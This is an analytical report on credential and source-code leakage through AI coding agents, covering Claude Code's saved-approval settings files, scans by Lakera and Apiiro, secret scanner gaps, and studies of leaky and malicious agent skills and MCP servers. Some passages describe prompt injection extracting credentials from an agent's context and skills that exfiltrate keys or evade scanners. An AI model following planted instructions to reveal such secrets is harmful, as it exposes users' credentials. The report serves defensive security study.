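Harmonic Security's annual figures show how easily a reader can mistake one kind of percentage for another. It would be wrong to conclude from the 30.3% that almost a third of prompts contain source code. Scaled down to 10,000 prompts and uploads, the data look like this:

- About 258 sensitive instances of any kind.
- About 78 instances of code.
- Code as a share of sensitive instances: 78 / 258, or 30%.
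- Code instances per prompt or upload: 78 / 10,000, or 0.78%.

The true share of prompts with flagged code could be slightly below 0.78%, because one prompt can contain more than one instance. It could also be higher if the software misses code.

The first percentage can change even if developers' behavior doesn't. If the legal and finance departments halved the number of instances they caused, the 180 instances that don't involve code would drop to 90. Code would then make up 78 of 168 instances, or 46%, which could be misreported as a surge in leaked source code.

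Between Netskope's two reports, source code fell from 42% to 35% of violations, but the number of source-code violations rose slightly, from about 22 a week (42% of 223 a month) to about 24 (35% of 69 a week). The rate stayed at about 0.5% of prompts, based on 18,000 prompts a month in the first report and 4,731 a week in the second. These estimates are rough, because Netskope's "average" organisation is a median and the two reports cover different sets of tools, but they give no sign that developers had become more careful.

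In Netskope's January report, an average of 3% of AI users at an organisation committed all 223 violations in a month. In the quarter of organisations with the most violations, the figures were 13% of users and 2,100 violations. A rate per prompt does not show how concentrated the violations are, which matters to a company deciding whether to retrain everybody or talk to a few people.

### What the monitors miss

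All three companies sell products that detect or block what they count, so a large number helps their business. Their data also covers only their own customers. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) points out that these customers may be more security-conscious than most organisations. Their employees could be better trained than average, which would make the results too low for companies in general.

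Netskope also has reason to suspect an undercount because half the organisations in its January report had no enforceable data protection policy for AI tools. An organisation that has no rules, or can't detect when someone breaks them, may record few violations however much code its developers send.

The largest gap in the data is on coding agents, which are hard to monitor from the browser. *GenAI Data Exposure* covers only browser activity and leaves out direct connections to a provider's API, which agents in a terminal usually use to reach their models. Harmonic Security's annual data include only 89,000 prompts from coding tools such as Copilot and Cursor, 0.4% of the total. Yet Cyberhaven found that 49.5% of developers at its customers used a coding assistant by December 2025.

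Those 89,000 prompts contained 2,637 sensitive instances, of which 12.8% were access keys, whereas credentials made up only about 1% of sensitive instances across all tools. People who send code evidently send keys along with it. Netskope notes that the passwords and keys it detects are typically inside source code or configuration files.

A network monitor can see agent traffic that passes through it, and Netskope attributes most of the growth in prompts to agents. An agent resends the same source file at each step, and Netskope doesn't explain whether it would count a single instruction as one prompt or dozens, or as one violation or dozens. Its rate of violations per prompt could therefore change when developers switch from chatbots to agents, even if they expose the same code.

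Cyberhaven also has software on employees' machines, but its newer figures measure the use of coding assistants, not the content sent to them. The six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) puts the share of developers with coding assistants at 60.5% in May 2026 and 55.5% in June. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers launched it 6.45 times per machine per day. These figures suggest that a great deal of code now travels by a route that browser monitoring can't detect, but they don't measure how much.

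Surveys could reach people whose employers do no monitoring. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the company CybSafe, in which 43% admitted sharing sensitive workplace information with AI tools. But it wasn't a poll of developers, and "sensitive workplace information" includes contracts and customer lists as well as code, so the result can't fill the gap that browser monitoring leaves.

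### From Samsung's ban to company accounts

The best-known early case involved Samsung Electronics. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that the company had banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after discovering that staff had uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. Samsung worried that it could not retrieve or delete data on outside servers, and that other users might see it.

In Netskope's January report, 90% of organisations blocked some AI applications, and the average organisation actively blocked 10. Over the year to October 2025, the share of AI users with an account managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%, while the share using personal applications fell from 78% to 47%. The move away from personal applications stalled around March 2026. By July, 30% of users relied on personal applications alone, and another 14% used both personal and organisation-managed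 ones.

Sending code to a provider has become an ordinary part of software work. In Netskope's July report, 75% of organisations used Claude Code and 58% used Codex, up from less than 1% for each a year earlier. A blanket ban would take away a tool that many developers use every day, so companies tend to regulate which accounts developers use and the contract terms with the provider.

Harmonic Security gives an example of how far the rules have loosened. An unnamed organisation found its engineers using fifteen coding tools. It bought them GitHub Copilot's Enterprise plan and, instead of blocking the other fourteen tools, installed credential detection across all of them. Harmonic Security says credential exposure then fell to zero, but outsiders can't check this. The detection flagged only credentials, so an engineer could still send the company's source code to any of the fifteen tools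 without setting off an alert.

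## Secrets in published agent settings and instruction files

Monitoring software can stop a key from reaching a model provider, but agents also leave copies of keys in the project folder, which developers often publish. Anyone can then find and count those copies. Most public counts cover one file, Claude Code's list of saved command approvals.

### How an approval becomes a leak

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a shell command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves a permission rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file inside the project folder. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern, but often it is the full command, word for word. The invented database password from the first section could become public in four steps:

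1. The model reads the password in the configuration file and writes it into a command that tests the connection.
2. The developer expects many more such tests and chooses not to be asked again.
3. The harness saves the exact command, including "maple-otter-42", as a rule.
4. The developer publishes the project, and the settings file goes with it.

A rule saved this way covers only the command it contains. If the developer later changes the password, a connection test with the new password doesn't match the rule. Claude Code then asks again, and a second approval saves the new password alongside the old one. Secrets seem to build up as the file grows. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Apiiro's finding that one in ten files over 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

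The saved rules are evidence that secrets pass through tool arguments, as they did in Khan's session logs. Unless the developer added the rule by hand, a model wrote the command, so the secret had been in the model's context. The file doesn't show how the secret got there. The Hacker News describes passwords that developers typed into commands, while in Cornelißen's example the model takes the password from the project's configuration.

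A better model would not necessarily prevent this, because the harness, not the model, saves the rule. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to write the complete approved command into a project file by default.

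### Why the file leaves the machine

Anthropic means the file to stay on the developer's computer. The first time Claude Code writes it inside a Git repository (a folder whose history the version-control program Git records), it adds the file to the user's global ignore list. Git on that computer then leaves the file out of every repository. Cornelißen lists three situations in which this fails:

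- The folder becomes a repository only after Claude Code has written the file.
- Someone copies the project to another computer, where Git has no such entry in its ignore list.
- Somebody has already committed the file, meaning recorded it in the project's history. Ignore rules don't apply to files that Git already tracks, so each new approval goes into the tracked copy without any notice to the user.

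Claude Code could avoid the second problem by adding the file to the project's own ignore list, which is copied along with the project, but it doesn't.

Secrets can also leak through package registries. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, builds each package from the contents of the project folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that npm doesn't exclude the `.claude` folder by default and gives no warning when a package contains it. Developers who list the files to publish will normally leave the folder out, but those who only list files to exclude may not think to add it.

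Deleting the file afterwards achieves little, because older versions remain in the Git history and in other people's copies of the repository. npm packages are permanent, and deprecating a version doesn't delete it.

### One in thirteen settings files on npm

Lakera, an AI security company, wrote a program that followed npm's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and checked it for the settings file. In *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages*, Williams (2026) reported the problem in April 2026 and credited researchers at the security company Check Point. Williams appears to describe the same scan rather than a second one.

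Out of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file, and 33 files in 30 packages contained credentials. These figures give very different rates depending on the denominator:

- About 0.9% of the packages included the settings file.
- About 7% of the packages that included it exposed a credential (30 of 428).
- About 0.065% of all the packages exposed a credential this way, or one in 1,550.

Lakera's own figure of one in thirteen divides 33 files by 428 packages. This mixes two units, but the result is close to the second rate. Lakera's figure describes the risk for someone who has already published the file, while the last rate applies to someone installing a random npm package.

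The credentials included npm publishing tokens, GitHub access tokens, and a complete npm login with user name, password and email address. A stolen publishing token is particularly dangerous because a thief could use it to release a malicious version of a package that people already trust. Lakera also counted email and password pairs for test accounts on developers' own machines, but these may be useless to anyone else.

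TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials "live", but Lakera's post doesn't report testing them. The 33 files therefore show that credentials were published, but how many still worked is unknown.

### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro's scan was much larger. Between 1 and 3 November 2026, the company searched public GitHub repositories for the same file, for older versions of it, and for some other places where agents save text. IT Post gives the most detailed breakdown:

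| Place | Files found | Files with a secret | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories | 1,122 (1.1%) | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file | Not given | Not given | 734 that were no longer in current copies |
| The settings file that teams share | 76,011 | 298 (0.4%) | Not given separately |
| All places, including agent transcripts | Not given | Not given | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

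Press reports conflict over the figure 1,122, which the table shows is the number of files, not secrets. Those files contain 1,379 secrets, and InfoQ reports another 1,160 from other places, which brings the total to exactly 2,539. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes these as distinct secrets.

More than half of the 2,539 secrets were in current copies of the local file, and another 29% were only in its history. A password could still be in the history after a developer had removed it from the file or deleted the file. The remaining 426 secrets were in the shared settings file, the transcripts and everything else.

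Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if it matched a provider's key format or was a password or token paired with the address of a publicly reachable host. Of the 1,379 secrets, 636 matched a key format and 743 were paired with a public address. "maple-otter-42" would count only if the test database had a public address. This definition excludes many placeholders and passwords for databases on a developer's laptop, but it also excludes real passwords for a company's internal systems.

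More than a third of the 1,379 secrets open a database directly. The largest group was 379 database passwords, followed by 122 powerful keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. There were also 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro linked the files to 63 organisations. The worst cases included an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database vendor and the owner password for a medical-records database.

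Apiiro didn't test any of the credentials. One organisation that it notified confirmed that its key had been live, but this isn't enough to estimate what share of the keys were live, since organisations whose keys had expired had little reason to reply. The file had been public for at least 217 days in half of the affected repositories, and for more than a year in 118 of them. Other users had also forked 74 of the repositories, making 211 copies on GitHub that contained the same secrets.

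### Why the two rates differ

The share of published settings files with a secret was about 7% in Lakera's scan and 1.1% in Apiiro's. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Lakera's figure (30 cases among 428 packages) is about 5% to 10%.

Part of the difference must come from the definitions, because Lakera counted test accounts on developers' own machines, while Apiiro required a recognised format or a public host. The scans also covered different populations. Everyone in Lakera's scan was publishing a package, which requires a token, and agents may well have handled that token in an approved command. Apiiro's 104,185 files include those of anyone who put a project on GitHub. Some of these people may have used Claude Code only briefly and so have short files, which rarely contain secrets.

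Neither rate applies to Claude Code users in general. Both scans covered only people who had published a file that was supposed to stay private, and nobody has reported how many users keep it private. The 1,994 repositories may also belong to fewer than 1,994 people, since one developer can have several projects.

### What ordinary scanners catch

Many developers rely on secret scanners to catch such leaks. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files in which it had found a secret. Gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. So at least one scanner flagged 907 files, but only 300 were flagged by both. Running both scanners therefore catches many more of the files than running either alone, but still misses about a fifth of them.

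The 215 are files, although TechSpot describes them as secrets. The number of missed secrets could be higher, because a scanner that finds one key in a file may overlook a password further down.

Scanners are good at recognising keys with a fixed prefix followed by a long random string, but a database password in the middle of a command can look like an ordinary word. A researcher quoted by TechTalks says that GitHub's own security tools similarly work well for known patterns in source code but were not designed for approved commands in an AI tool's settings.

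The test favours Apiiro, which sells security products. Apiiro chose the files by its own method, so it couldn't miss any of them, and the comparison can't show secrets that gitleaks or TruffleHog would have found and Apiiro did not. The result is good evidence that the two scanners miss some kinds of secrets, but it isn't a fair ranking of the three detectors.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands in the past and that the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". He also argued that the file should never be in a repository. He said Claude Code adds the file to the ignore list when creating it, so people must have created and committed the public copies by hand.

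Apiiro's data fit that explanation poorly. The company traced the history of 1,105 affected repositories, and 539 had a commit that changed the settings file and listed Claude as a co-author. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's commit instructions warn against including two common kinds of credentials file but don't mention its own settings file. A co-authored commit doesn't prove that the agent first added the file, or that the secret arrived in that commit. A developer might have added the file months earlier and then asked Claude to commit all recent changes. But the agent was evidently involved in about half the cases, and the gaps in the ignore list are enough to explain how the file could get into a repository without anyone creating it by hand.

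Cherny mainly recommended auto mode, in which classifiers decide on routine permission requests so that the user doesn't have to maintain a list of rules. This should leave fewer saved approvals, and therefore fewer saved passwords. Another forum user pointed out that auto mode still asks about some sensitive commands and can save those too, which Cherny called a "good catch". These may be the commands that contain credentials, so auto mode could reduce the number of harmless rules much more than the number of dangerous ones. Neither Cherny nor Apiiro has published counts that would show whether it does.

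Anthropic plans to prototype a basic secret scan for Claude Code and a change to auto mode so that it catches such cases. Cherny gave no date for either. A basic scan would probably catch keys in well-known formats and miss many of the database passwords, for the same reasons that gitleaks and TruffleHog do. Saving a pattern with the credential left out would avoid the need to recognise every secret, but the harness would need a way to determine which part of a command can safely vary.

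A user filed a public bug report about the problem on 11 August 2025, and an automated system closed it as "not planned" on 3 January after 60 days without activity. According to The Hacker News, users then filed three more reports, and Anthropic replied to none of them. TechSpot mentions later reports that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the file to an ignore list and could write sensitive commands to another file that Git didn't ignore.

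GitHub, which hosts the leaked files and also sells a coding agent, argued on its blog in October that tools that help developers produce more software should also do more to protect it (Havens, 2026, *Secret protection must scale with software*).

### Safer approvals and their price

Apiiro advises developers to replace every credential that has ever been in the file before cleaning up the repository. A developer who cleans up first leaves the credentials usable in the meantime and may think the job is done. Even people who have never committed the file should check it, since it stays on the disk in plain text, where malicious software can read it.

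Cornelißen suggests using environment variables for secrets in commands, so that when the developer approves a command, the rule saved in the settings file contains the variable's name and not its value. This takes very little effort, but the value can still reach the model if a command prints it.

Cornelißen also suggests approving a pattern that covers a family of commands. This too keeps the arguments out of the file, but it gives the agent more freedom than an exact rule, which might permit only one connection test with one password. A pattern that permits every command beginning with the name of the database program would save no password, but it would let the agent delete tables without asking, perhaps because of a prompt injection. Developers who switch from exact commands to patterns should therefore keep the patterns narrow to limit the risk of misuse.

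### Files that teams publish on purpose

An ignore list doesn't protect agent files that teams commit deliberately, such as Claude Code's shared settings file. Apiiro's scan found secrets in 298 of these shared files, or 0.4%, about a third of the rate for the local settings file. The rate may be lower because people take more care with a file their colleagues will read, or because they save fewer approvals in it.

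Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md belong to the same group, but secrets get into them without any approval. People commit a line with the test database login because it is useful to the whole team. Apiiro's breakdown gives no separate figure for instruction files, and the rate for settings files can't be used as an estimate, because people write instructions on purpose while a harness collects approvals automatically.

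Other agents' folders can also contain secrets, even if those agents don't save approved commands. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that secrets were accumulating in the folders of several coding assistants, including Cursor and Continue, and that developers were pushing them to public repositories. Cornelißen recommends treating all such folders, and the notes agents keep for later sessions, as carefully as a file of passwords.

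### Do AI-assisted commits leak more?

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, scans public GitHub for secrets of every kind and then checks whether an AI tool helped with the commit. AI CERTs' *Secret Sprawl 2026*, an article by a certification company, reports that GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Apiiro's total is less than 0.01% of that number, so saved approvals account for a tiny share of the secrets leaked on public GitHub.

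About 3.2% of commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. GitGuardian put the finding in the title of a video, *Claude Code Co-authored Commits Leak Secrets At 2× The Baseline* (2026). This is an association, and it has several possible explanations that don't involve the agent making anyone more careless.

The size of the commits could account for all of it. TFiR, a technology news site, summarises GitGuardian's results as twice the leak rate and three to four times the code volume for AI coding tools. Suppose each ordinary commit has a 1.5% chance of containing a secret, and a larger commit is equivalent to several ordinary ones. The chance for a commit k times as large is then:

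1 − (1 − 0.015)^k

For k = 2.15, this gives 3.2%, so commits by Claude Code would need to be only slightly more than twice as large as others to produce the whole difference. If they were three times as large, the expected rate would be 4.4%, and the observed 3.2% would mean that they leaked less per line of code than other commits. It is unclear from the summary whether the extra volume is per commit or per developer, so this calculation can't establish whether commit size explains the difference. Still, a rate per commit is a poor measure when one group writes much more code per commit.

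The kind of project could matter just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of commits in new projects contain a secret and 1% in established ones, whoever writes them. If 73% of Claude Code's commits and 17% of other commits were in new projects, their rates would be 3.2% and 1.5% respectively, even though the agent had no effect. New projects often connect to outside services for the first time, and GitGuardian found that leaked credentials for AI services alone grew by 81% in 2025.

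The co-author label is also only a rough guide to whether the developer or the agent introduced a secret. It applies to the whole commit, so if a developer pastes a key into a file and asks Claude Code to commit the work, the leak counts as AI-assisted. If the agent writes the code and the developer commits it by hand, nothing marks the commit as AI-assisted. A secret in that commit would raise the baseline and make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

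Coding agents could plausibly cause secret leaks. An agent that commits its own settings file publishes any secrets in it, and Apiiro's 539 repositories suggest that this happens. Agents also write working code quickly, and the quickest way to make a connection work is to put the key in the source file. According to AI CERTs, however, the gap narrowed late in the year, which GitGuardian linked to proactive scanning. If scanning did narrow the gap, the leak rate depends heavily on what surrounds the model and isn't a fixed property of AI-written code.

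A better comparison would follow the same developers in the same repositories before and after they adopted an agent, and count secrets per thousand lines. It would also separate keys that the agent wrote from keys that it only committed. The doubled rate justifies scanning AI-assisted commits closely, but until such a study is published, it is weak evidence that the agent caused the leaks.

### Secrets that public scans cannot find

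Public scans don't cover private repositories, which probably contain a large share of companies' agent files. A password there is safer from strangers, but every employee with access can read it, and so can anyone who steals such an employee's login. Secrets could be more common in private repositories than in public ones, because developers may be less careful with code they expect to stay private, but they could equally be less common if employers scan their own repositories well.

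Scans of published files also miss any secret that reached a model without being saved in one. If the developer in the first section's example had approved the command only once, the provider would still have received the password, but Apiiro would have found nothing. The scans therefore give a minimum for one visible consequence of secret leakage, and they can't be scaled up to estimate how many secrets agents send to providers.

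*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the endpoint security vendor Glow, describes coding agents that attached screenshots to their summaries of code changes and posted them publicly. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. A scanner that searches text for key formats won't detect a password in a screenshot.

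## Credential leaks in agent skills and tool servers

Developers extend their agents with skills and MCP servers that other people wrote. Many of these need a credential, such as a calendar login or a weather service key, so careless or dishonest authors can leak the secrets of everyone who installs their code.

### How a script's output reaches the model

The written instructions in a skill are in a file called SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how Claude loads a skill:

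1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the skill's name and short description in the system prompt.
2. When a request matches the description, the model reads SKILL.md, and the instructions enter the context.
3. If the instructions call for a script, the model runs it through the shell. The script's code stays on the disk, and only its output enters the context.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that a skill's script is an ordinary program with the user's privileges. It can read environment variables and private keys even when its task doesn't require them. In Claude Code it also has the same network access as any other program on the computer, whereas skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access.

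A script can use a secret without exposing it to the model. Suppose a backup skill reads the password "maple-otter-42" from the configuration file and logs in to the test database. If the script prints only "backup complete", the model never receives the password. But the skill's author may have added a line that prints the login details while debugging a connection problem, then forgotten to remove it. The harness adds everything the script prints to the conversation as a tool result, so the next model request would send the password to the provider.

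A forgotten line like this does little harm when a developer runs the script alone in a terminal. Li and colleagues warn that when an agent runs it, a later prompt injection in the same conversation could extract the password, whereas an attacker would need disk access to read an ordinary log file.

A skill's written instructions can also cause leaks, even if its code has no faults. *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), a report by the security company Snyk, describes an email skill that tells the agent to give the user an inbox address containing the API key. An agent that follows these instructions puts the key in the chat history.

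### A study of 17,022 skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, searched for such leaks on SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026. The study had four phases:

1. **Collection.** The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of the marketplace.
2. **Static filtering.** They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials. They then kept skills whose instructions told the agent to handle a credential or contained manipulative language, and skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156.
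3. **Sandbox runs.** They ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container, using mock credentials with unique markers. Each skill had three runs on an ordinary task and three on material with a planted instruction to reveal credentials. To stay in the study, it had to show signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one run with a planted instruction. 1,427 skills did.
4. **Manual classification.** Three of the researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation described. They judged 907 benign, since a weather skill, for example, has to send its key to the weather service. They classified 437 as negligent and 83 as malicious.

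The 520 affected skills, 437 negligent and 83 malicious, make up 3.1% of the sample. With a sample this large, chance could shift the rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so the same method would probably find about 5,200 affected skills on the whole marketplace. The method misses some leaks because, for example, its code analysis doesn't follow a credential once the program copies it into another variable.

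Chen and colleagues found 1,708 issues in the 520 skills and sorted them into ten patterns:

| Group | Pattern | What the skill does | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Information exposure | Prints credentials in logs or debugging output | 1,007 |
| Negligent | Hardcoded credentials | Contains a credential in its code, documentation or settings | 249 |
| Negligent | Insecure storage | Passes a credential in a command or web address that other programs may record | 110 |
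| Negligent | Artifact leakage | Leaves a credential in a temporary file, cache or shell history | 5 |
| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Lets an outsider control the computer | 176 |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | Disguises its code to get past scanners | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | Steals keys or tricks the user into giving them up | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Sends private data, such as keystrokes, to an outsider | 12 |
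| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Uses the computer to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Malicious | Persistence | Keeps an outsider's access open | 1 |

The study's best-known figure, 73.5%, is logging's share of the 1,371 negligent issues. Logging makes up 59% of all 1,708 issues. That total includes disguising code and mining cryptocurrency, which are not leaks in themselves, so it is not a count of leaked credentials.

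The two most common patterns also tend to expose different people's credentials. A hardcoded credential usually belongs to the skill's author and becomes public immediately, since anyone who downloads the skill can read it. Printing is more common, and a printed credential usually belongs to the user. It goes to the model provider and the user's own transcript, so a thief still needs a way to get it from there.

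About 72% of the cases of hardcoded credentials came from projects whose commit messages mentioned AI assistance. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits, but they don't report how many of the other skills came from such projects. If that share was also about 72%, the figure would not be evidence that AI assistance makes hardcoding more likely.

### What "exploitable" means here

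Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning they leaked credentials while running in the sandbox. The credentials were mock ones, and the researchers did not observe any thefts. Printing a credential where the model could read it counted as a leak and was the most common route, found in 394 skills. The 54 skills not called exploitable contain hardcoded credentials that didn't surface when the skills ran.

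The paper states that the 466 skills leak during normal use, which is hard to reconcile with its own classification. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified only because they leaked after a planted instruction. The other 283 affected skills, 1.7% of the sample, leaked consistently on ordinary tasks. For the total to reach 466, at least 183 of the 237 must have leaked in exactly one ordinary run, yet the paper describes this group as behaving normally without an attack. It also lists 481 skills as exploitable during execution, more than the 466 it calls exploitable overall.

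When a planted instruction succeeds, the skill may not be at fault. An agent with keys in its environment might reveal them with no skill installed, and Chen and colleagues describe no comparison run without the skill. In an experiment on a different kind of flaw, Li and colleagues gave an agent 200 skills with suspected flaws in their code, along with content containing a planted command. The agent was based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The command ran in 97 cases. When the researchers repeated those 97 with a tool that didn't use a shell, the command reached a flaw in the skill in only 10. In most of the others, the agent's own shell had run the command before the skill started.

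### Repairs and surviving copies

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours and has removed all 83 malicious skills. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials, or about 98 if that percentage refers to the 107 skills with this pattern. Elsewhere, however, the paper implies that all 107 repositories removed their credentials. It gives no repair rate for the 352 skills that print credentials, so many of those skills may still print them.

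The researchers found credentials that developers had removed from their repositories still present in more than 50 forks, because deleting a line from the original doesn't delete it from other people's copies. They don't report how many developers also replaced the credentials. They call the surviving credentials "active" but don't describe testing whether they still worked.

Malicious code persisted after removal in the same way. One malicious program had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names. After someone reported one of these skills, a search by name found four remaining forks, but it couldn't have found renamed copies.

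### Why other studies report different rates

Li and colleagues searched all 48,682 skills listed on the ClawHub marketplace in March 2026 for ones that print credentials. Their program traced credentials through the code and flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of these, the code near the print command suggested a credential, but a manual check confirmed only 22 leaks. Another 2,075 flagged skills lacked such evidence. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 of them and found 6 leaks, which suggests about 125 among the 2,075.

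That is about 147 skills, or 0.3% of ClawHub, compared with 352 of the 17,022 skills (2.1%) in Chen's sample. Chance doesn't explain the sevenfold gap, because even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the sample of 100 would raise Li's rate to only about 0.6%.

Part of the gap comes from how the papers define a leak. Li and colleagues counted a leak only if the skill printed a real secret value, and they excluded host names, credential names and partly masked keys. Chen and colleagues seem to use a broader category, since their examples include user IDs and service addresses. The methods also differ. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, so they could catch secrets that appear only at run time, and they included leaks that needed a planted instruction. Li and colleagues relied on reading code for this count and call their 22 a lower bound.

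The two marketplaces may also attract different authors, but similar shares of their skills seem to contain code. The share is 44.3% on ClawHub and at least 40% in Chen's sample, where the keyword search alone matched code in 6,893 skills.

The gap is even wider for hardcoded credentials. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched 238,180 unique skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and found 12 working credentials. At that rate, Chen and colleagues' sample would contain about one, but they found 107 skills with hardcoded credentials. Holzbauer and colleagues tested credentials where they could and counted only those that worked, while Chen and colleagues report no such test. Many of the 107 skills may therefore contain expired or revoked credentials.

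At the other extreme, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted vulnerabilities of any kind, including ones that have nothing to do with credentials.

| Study | Skills | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Embedded credentials that worked | 12 credentials, or one per 20,000 skills |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 | Printing a genuine secret | About 0.3%, mostly extrapolated |
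| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | Any of the ten patterns | 3.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Instructions that make the agent handle secrets in plain text | 7.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |

### Malicious skills

The 83 malicious skills are about 0.5% of Chen's sample. One advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credentials file and sent it to an outsider. Its instructions looked harmless, and the model wouldn't normally see the script's code, so neither the user nor the agent had an obvious reason to suspect it.

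The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that researchers had found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. Many posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed malware. The malware stole keys for cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets, login keys for other machines, and passwords saved in browsers. A fake trading skill that Chen and colleagues describe contacted the server used in this campaign. Some of their 83 skills may therefore come from the same attackers, and there are probably far fewer attackers than skills.

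Malicious skills can be difficult to distinguish from careless ones. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, judged 49 likely malicious, including a shopping skill called buy-anything that collects full credit card details. Snyk lists a skill of that name among those that are functional and "not active malware". That skill is dangerous whatever its author intended, because it asks for the card number and security code, puts them in a command, and offers to remember them for next time.

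Results differ even more between automated scanners. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, scanners classed 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious but only 6% on another marketplace, SkillsDirectory. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 flagged cases together with the GitHub projects that contained the skills, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests most of the alarms were false, but the 0.52% figure can't be applied to skills in general. The sample excluded ClawHub, where the trading campaign took place, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project to check. An attacker could also get a malicious skill past this check by building a project that looks harmless.

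A safe skill can become dangerous later if someone else takes over its repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account name. They reserved the names to prevent this.

### How MCP servers get their credentials

An MCP server usually needs a credential for the service it connects to, such as a company wiki. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that found 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password.

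These figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report by the security company Astrix. The company's researchers collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring those with many stars. They had a language model classify the repositories' README files, which explain how to install a program, but didn't analyse the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages probably describe about 3,700 servers.

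Skverer warns that the model probably can't judge reliably whether a server needs credentials. It also couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. The three figures (53%, 8.5% and 26.4%) add up to 88%, so they seem to be shares of all servers, not only of those that need a credential. Even if every unidentified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be 35%, still well below 53%. Static keys were therefore the most common method in October 2025, if the README files were accurate and the model read them correctly. The report is more than a year old, and Astrix released a tool for managing such keys alongside it.

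OAuth was rare partly because the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification makes authorization optional and recommends that servers running on the user's own machine take credentials from the environment. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, this still holds in the July 2026 revision. In Skverer's report, 79% of the servers that used API keys read them from environment variables.

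An MCP server has two connections to protect, one with the agent and one with the service it accesses, such as a wiki. The protocol's OAuth rules cover the first. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* by peteski22 (2025) says the June 2025 version of the protocol had no standard method for the second, and argues that even official servers couldn't follow the recommended practice. A server can therefore use OAuth with the agent and still hold a static key for the wiki.

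Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and Postgres took credentials from command arguments or environment variables, whose values often come from configuration files. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

### What a leaked key or token gives away

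Suppose the wiki server uses a static key that can read and edit every page and never expires. The user gives the key to the server, which sends it to the wiki with each request. If the server prints the key in an error message, the harness passes the message to the model. Anyone who later finds the key in a transcript can read and edit every page, from any computer, until somebody revokes the key.

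With OAuth, the user logs in at the wiki and approves limited access. The server might then receive a token that can read one section for an hour. The token can leak in the same error message, and Ganesan notes that anyone who holds an OAuth token can use it by default. But a thief could use this one only to read that section, and only until the hour is up.

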